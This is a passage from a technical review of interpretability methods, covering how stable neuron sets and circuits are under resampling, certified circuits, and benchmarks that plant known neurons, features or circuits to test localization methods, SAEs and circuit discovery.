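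The neurons a model uses also change during training. Removing the set identified at 84 billion tokens from the final model raised the loss by only 0.14 nats more than removing random sets did, and the interval for this difference included zero.

### Why a probe can't see the change

Wilam also trained linear probes to tell each construct from other uses of its token, and tested them on basic shapes that were not in their training data. The median accuracy over 164 constructs was 65% with activations from the untrained network, 99.8% at the first checkpoint, after 0.2% of training, and 99.9% at the end. Probes for the two roles of "for" were also almost perfect from the first checkpoint.

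Accuracy this close to 100% shows only that the information remained available somewhere in the layer, not that the sets of neurons kept changing or that the model came to rely on them more. The distance of new prompts from the probe's boundary did vary during training, but it is a single number per construct and doesn't identify individual neurons.

This is somewhat unfair to probes, because it compares their accuracy with the overlap of lists, which measures something else. Wilam trained probes directly on the neurons for 31 constructs, so a fairer comparison would rank the neurons by the probe's weights in both draws and calculate a ceiling for the probe. The bootstrap refits of the hallucination probe are the closest existing test of this.

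### Stability tests for circuits

Researchers have measured similar noise in circuits, which are subnetworks of connected components that carry out a task. The usual methods score every connection, average the scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones, so a circuit also depends on a ranking and a cutoff.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this search in three language models. Circuits from bootstrap samples of the same prompts had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for new data sets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Oddly, resampling changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did. One possible reason is that the averages cover different tasks, since the team did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts.

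They tentatively suggest that a circuit needs a mean overlap of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples to count as stable. The two draws for the "for" loop overlap by 0.77, which would fall just short, although redrawing names is a different test from a bootstrap.

The search's settings can matter as much as the data. In one task, changing how the search averaged the scores and what it put in place of removed activations lowered the overlap with a reference circuit to 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared only three. Because they differed in size, their overlap could not have exceeded 0.36.

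*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes one set of scores under many settings and keeps the connections that remain under all of them. If the settings differed only in how many top-ranked connections they kept, the result would be the smallest circuit, so the method adds information only if the settings also differ in other ways.

Better scores can reduce the noise from sampling. Both methods that Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compared change the input from one version to another in K steps and record a gradient g at each step. If a is the activation on a connection, the scores are

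$$\text{EAP-IG: }\frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k,\qquad \text{CEAP: }\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and stays at 1 in the second, while the gradient is 0 in the first step and 4 in the second. The activation does not change in the step where the gradient is nonzero, so CEAP gives a score of 0, but EAP-IG still gives 2. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts each, circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

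Neither a better score nor training models to have sparse connections removed the dependence on wording. The team found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. New prompts from the same templates would have given stable circuits and hidden this difference. The fixed shapes in Wilam's prompts could hide a similar difference, which is another reason to sample new shapes.

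Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) go further in *Certified Circuits* and offer a guarantee. They delete each example with probability p, run the search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs, much as in stability selection.

The guarantee covers a limited number of changes to the data. Suppose someone changes r examples. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and the search then runs on the same data as before. The changes can therefore lower a component's share of runs by at most 1 − pʳ, and the share stays above one half as long as

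$$r\le\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p}$$

With the team's usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the limit is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one image. By this argument, most runs would still select the component after the change, though not necessarily 95% of them. Deleting 99% of the examples raises the limit to 59 but leaves each run with only 1% of the data.

In an image classifier, the certified circuits kept 34% of the components and recognized 95% of the pictures of their class, while ordinary circuits kept 70% and recognized 83%. But the team tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On a collection of difficult pictures, the certified circuits recognized 94% and the full network 7%, which suggests that the circuits favour their own class.

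Certification also removed some misleading components. For digital watches, it dropped some neurons that respond to hands and wrists, because the search did not select them consistently. If every picture had shown a watch on a wrist, the search would probably have selected those neurons in every run, and the guarantee would have covered them too.

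## Planted units: tests where the right answer is known

A search can consistently return the same units and still be wrong. In the worked calculation, if the labelling model mistook wolves for dogs, every run could return the same wolf units.

Testing one method against another's answers doesn't show that either is correct, because both can be wrong in the same way. *LACUNA* (2026), a test for methods that make language models forget things, calls this approach circular.

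Researchers can instead choose some units, train the network to store something in them, and check whether a search finds those units. Oikarinen and colleagues deliberately damaged correct labels to test scoring methods, and planting units gives researchers similar control over the units.

### Writing a sentence into chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, ran such a test on four language models: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), GPT2-XL (1.5 billion), and two Pythia models (2.8 and 6.9 billion). They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models were trained on older data, so they could not have memorized these sentences.

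Each neuron in these models has a vector of outgoing weights. A layer multiplies each vector by its neuron's activation and adds up the results. For each sentence, the team took a fresh copy of the model, picked 0.1% or 1% of the vectors at random, and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. Pythia-2.8B has 32 layers of 10,240 neurons, so 0.1% is about 328 planted neurons.

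They then tested five ways of scoring neurons:

- Zero-out switches off one neuron at a time and measures how much the model's error on the text rises.
- Activations multiplies a neuron's average absolute activation by the length of its weight vector.
- Integrated gradients (IG) raises a layer's activations from zero to their actual values in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way.
- Slimming learns a mask, which multiplies each neuron's activation by a number between 0 and 1. An L1 penalty pushes these numbers towards zero while training keeps the error on the text low, and the final numbers are the scores.
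- Hard Concrete also learns a mask, but pushes its values towards exactly 0 or 1.

The last two come from pruning, which shrinks networks by removing unneeded parts. For Pythia-2.8B, the table shows recall, the percentage of planted neurons that are among the top-ranked ones. The cutoff selects the same percentage of neurons in every layer.

| Method | 0.1% planted, top 0.1% | Top 0.2% | Top 0.5% | 1% planted, top 1% | Top 2% | Top 5% |
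|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 48.5 | 67.3 | 86.7 | 34.3 | 50.1 | 72.1 |
| Slimming | 48.3 | 63.5 | 73.9 | 37.0 | 50.7 | 61.5 |
| IG | 18.0 | 23.3 | 30.2 | 11.6 | 16.9 | 23.9 |
| Zero-out | 16.5 | 21.1 | 26.6 | 10.6 | 15.0 | 21.4 |
| Activations | 21.6 | 34.6 | 52.5 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 30.5 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Every method does much better than chance, and the two pruning methods do best. Chang and colleagues suggest that the pruning methods do better because they mask many neurons together, while the others consider each neuron separately. When 0.1% of neurons were planted, Hard Concrete found 46% to 56% of them across the four models with a cut that kept 0.1% of neurons, and 68% to 94% with a cut that kept 0.5%.

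The cut can also change which method looks better. With 1% of the neurons planted, IG finds more of them than Activations at the top 1% and 2%, but fewer at the top 5%.

### What recall leaves out

Recall can only rise as the cut widens, so it needs to be read together with precision, the share of the kept neurons that are planted. If T neurons are planted, the cut keeps k, and h of those are planted, then

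$$\text{recall}=\frac{h}{T},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{h}{k}=\text{recall}\times\frac{T}{k}$$

Since T is known here, precision follows from the published recall. The table does this for Hard Concrete in Pythia-2.8B, with 328 planted neurons.

| Cut | Neurons kept | Planted neurons found | Recall | Precision | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 328 | 159 | 48.5% | 48.5% | 100% |
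| Top 0.2% | 655 | 221 | 67.3% | 33.7% | 50% |
| Top 0.5% | 1,638 | 284 | 86.7% | 17.3% | 20% |

At the top 0.5%, the method finds most of the planted neurons, but about five of every six neurons it selects were not planted. Most of these errors are unavoidable at this cutoff, as the last column shows. At the top 0.1%, where a perfect method would make no errors, about half of the selected neurons are still wrong, and the selected set has a Jaccard overlap of only 0.32 with the planted set.

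The neurons just below a cut are much less likely to be planted than those above it. Widening the cut from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 328 neurons, of which 62 (19%) are planted. Widening it further to 0.5% adds neurons of which only about 6% are planted. In a real search, where T is unknown, a researcher couldn't see this decline.

Some of the apparent errors may not be errors, because the calculation assumes that every planted neuron helps to store the sentence, and training may have needed only some of them. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that recall was higher when they planted fewer neurons, even though chance recall was ten times lower. If only half of the planted neurons helped to store the sentence, a perfect method could have a recall of 50% when k equals T.

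The team also tried ranking all neurons together instead of layer by layer. This usually lowered recall, because the methods gave higher scores to neurons in the early layers. For IG in GPT2-XL, with 0.1% of neurons planted and the top 0.5% kept, recall fell from 29.7% to 6.0%. Ranking layer by layer had an advantage in this test because it keeps an equal share of each layer, and the random planting had spread the neurons almost evenly over the layers. Researchers who study a natural concept don't know how it is spread, so they can't count on this advantage.

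### Deleting texts that the model memorized by itself

The second test uses texts that the models had memorized during their ordinary training. For each Pythia model, the team found 505 passages where, given the first 32 tokens, the model reproduced the next 48 almost word for word. For GPT2-XL, they collected 105 texts, mostly by hand, including poems, quotations and software licences. They set aside five texts per model to tune the methods.

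Nobody knows which neurons store these texts, so the team switched off the top-ranked neurons for one text and measured how many of its tokens the model still predicted correctly. With the same neurons off, they also measured accuracy on all the other memorized texts, which a precise deletion should leave intact. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points for Pythia-6.9B. Zero-out is missing because it takes about 8.5 hours per text on this model, compared with about a minute for Hard Concrete.

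| Method | Target text, top 0.1% | Other texts | Ratio | Target text, top 0.5% | Other texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.2 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 57.7 | 14.7 | 3.9 |
| Slimming | 24.1 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 48.7 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| IG | 16.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 32.3 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Activations | 11.5 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 26.8 | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | | 0.2 | 0.2 | |

Hard Concrete erases the most target text, but IG is more selective at the wider cut. As in Han and colleagues' ablations, a wider cut increases the difference between the target's loss and the other texts' loss but lowers their ratio. The damage to other texts varies by model. In GPT2-XL, the target lost 57.1 points and the other texts lost only 4.8 when Hard Concrete's top 0.5% was removed.

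When removing neurons damaged texts other than the target, those texts were often related to it. Removing the neurons for one postal address damaged other addresses, and the same happened among quotations from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. One small set of neurons was involved in both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. The method may have failed to separate the neurons for these texts, or the model may use the same neurons for them, in which case no method could separate them. The deletion test doesn't show which explanation is correct.

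The pruning methods lead in both tests, but the order of the other methods is not always the same. In the two Pythia models, Activations found more planted neurons than IG when 0.1% were planted, while IG did better at deletion. Chang and colleagues report that both tests rank the methods in the same order. Their results support the choice of a pruning method more than they support the full ranking.

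### From a text to a concept

A memorized text is a single string of words, whereas a concept such as "plural noun" applies to many different inputs. The methods in these tests are meant to explain the model's error on one text. They need no labels because they don't compare inputs with and without a property. The tests therefore can't show what happens when a labelling model makes mistakes.

The relation between recall, precision and k does carry over, because it holds for any set of units. The results also fit the earlier point that the best individual units may not make the best set. Zero-out measures exactly the effect of switching off one neuron, but it was not the best method for choosing a group to switch off. It is not yet known whether the pruning methods would also be best for concepts.

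### Synthetic features for sparse autoencoders

To test SAEs, researchers can plant the concepts themselves by generating artificial activations from known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, do this on a much larger scale than their earlier experiments with 5 and 50 features. Their standard data set has 16,384 features, each a direction d in a space of 768 dimensions. An activation is the sum of the features present, multiplied by their strengths c, plus a constant b:

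$$a=\sum_i c_i d_i+b$$

On average, 34 features are present at once. Some are common and others rare, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can occur only if "dog" does.

Because the correct answer is known for every input, researchers can match each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and calculate the latent's precision, recall and F1-score as a detector of that feature. The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, since real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. At most a quarter of the features can therefore have their own latent.

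None of the five SAE designs was perfect. Matryoshka SAEs gave the best latents despite reconstructing the activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one after another, reconstructed the activations better, partly by exploiting accidental overlap between the features' directions without learning the features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more extreme case, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Its SAEs had the correct number of latents, and the correct number were active. Three designs, including Matryoshka, explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data.

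The two studies give different impressions of Matryoshka SAEs, possibly because features are more crowded in the second study. In SynthSAEBench, a feature's closest neighbour has an average similarity of about 0.15. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average would be roughly 0.35, which would make the second study's features much harder to tell apart. How well results on synthetic data apply to a language model depends on how similar the two are.

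### Planted circuits

*InterpBench* (2024) contains 86 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) with known circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds further cases and describes how to make them. A researcher writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr turns the program into weights. These weights look unusual, so the researcher then trains a new transformer that carries out the same computation with the same circuit but has more ordinary weights.

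On these models, the ACDC method identified the true circuits substantially better than Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of a method based on integrated gradients. By contrast, learned masks did best on planted sentences. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that measures how faithfully a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour, found that both mask learning and attribution methods (including gradient-based ones) did better than other approaches. These tests use different models, tasks and units, so they don't show that any one method is best overall.

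### Are planted units too easy, or too strange?

The main objection to all these tests is that planted units may differ from natural ones. InterpBench's models are very small, and each has one circuit, while a language model handles many tasks with the same components. Chang and colleagues trained their chosen neurons on only one sentence. *LACUNA* criticizes this kind of injection for not balancing the new information with general language modelling, and plants knowledge in individual weights instead of whole neurons.

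*Memorization Sinks* (2025) gives evidence of this difference. Under standard training, memorized text was hard to separate from a model's general abilities. Forcing repeated texts into a reserved set of components made the model learn less well, and removing that set later still harmed its performance. Ordinary training therefore tends not to produce neatly separated memories.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that an easy test is still useful as a minimum requirement. SAEs assume that concepts are directions, which is true by construction in the synthetic data, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work in a real model. They add that their data reproduces several patterns seen in real SAEs, including the good latents and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs. This is a fair reason to count failures against a method, provided that the synthetic data isn't harder than real activations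 in some other way, but not to trust a method just because it passes.

Another reply is to make the planting more natural. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters from scratch, inserting each chosen text into the training data a random number of times, from 0 to 256. They also trained matching models without the insertions. The models store these texts in the ordinary way, so nobody knows where the texts are stored. A localization method could still be tested on texts that a model never saw. If it gave neurons equally high scores for those texts, its results for the memorized texts would be little evidence of where they are stored.

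Researchers can also use natural neurons that earlier experiments have tied to a task. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which introduces a mask-learning method unrelated to Matryoshka SAEs, measures how many of these neurons each method recovers as k varies. With some training settings, the new method did at least as well as IG. But when the team changed one constant in Adam, the algorithm that trains the mask, from 0.01 to 0.00000001, the method's recall fell to chance, the same level as the other mask-learning methods.

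Adam divides each neuron's gradient by its recent size plus this constant, which may explain the fall. With the tiny constant, gradients of 0.001 and 0.00001 lead to almost equal steps, so important and unimportant neurons move at almost the same speed. With the larger constant, the step for the 0.001 gradient is about 90 times as large as the other. Learned masks had found planted sentences better than any other method, but that did not guarantee they would find these natural neurons. A list of this kind may also omit neurons that matter, so it is better suited to measuring recall than precision.
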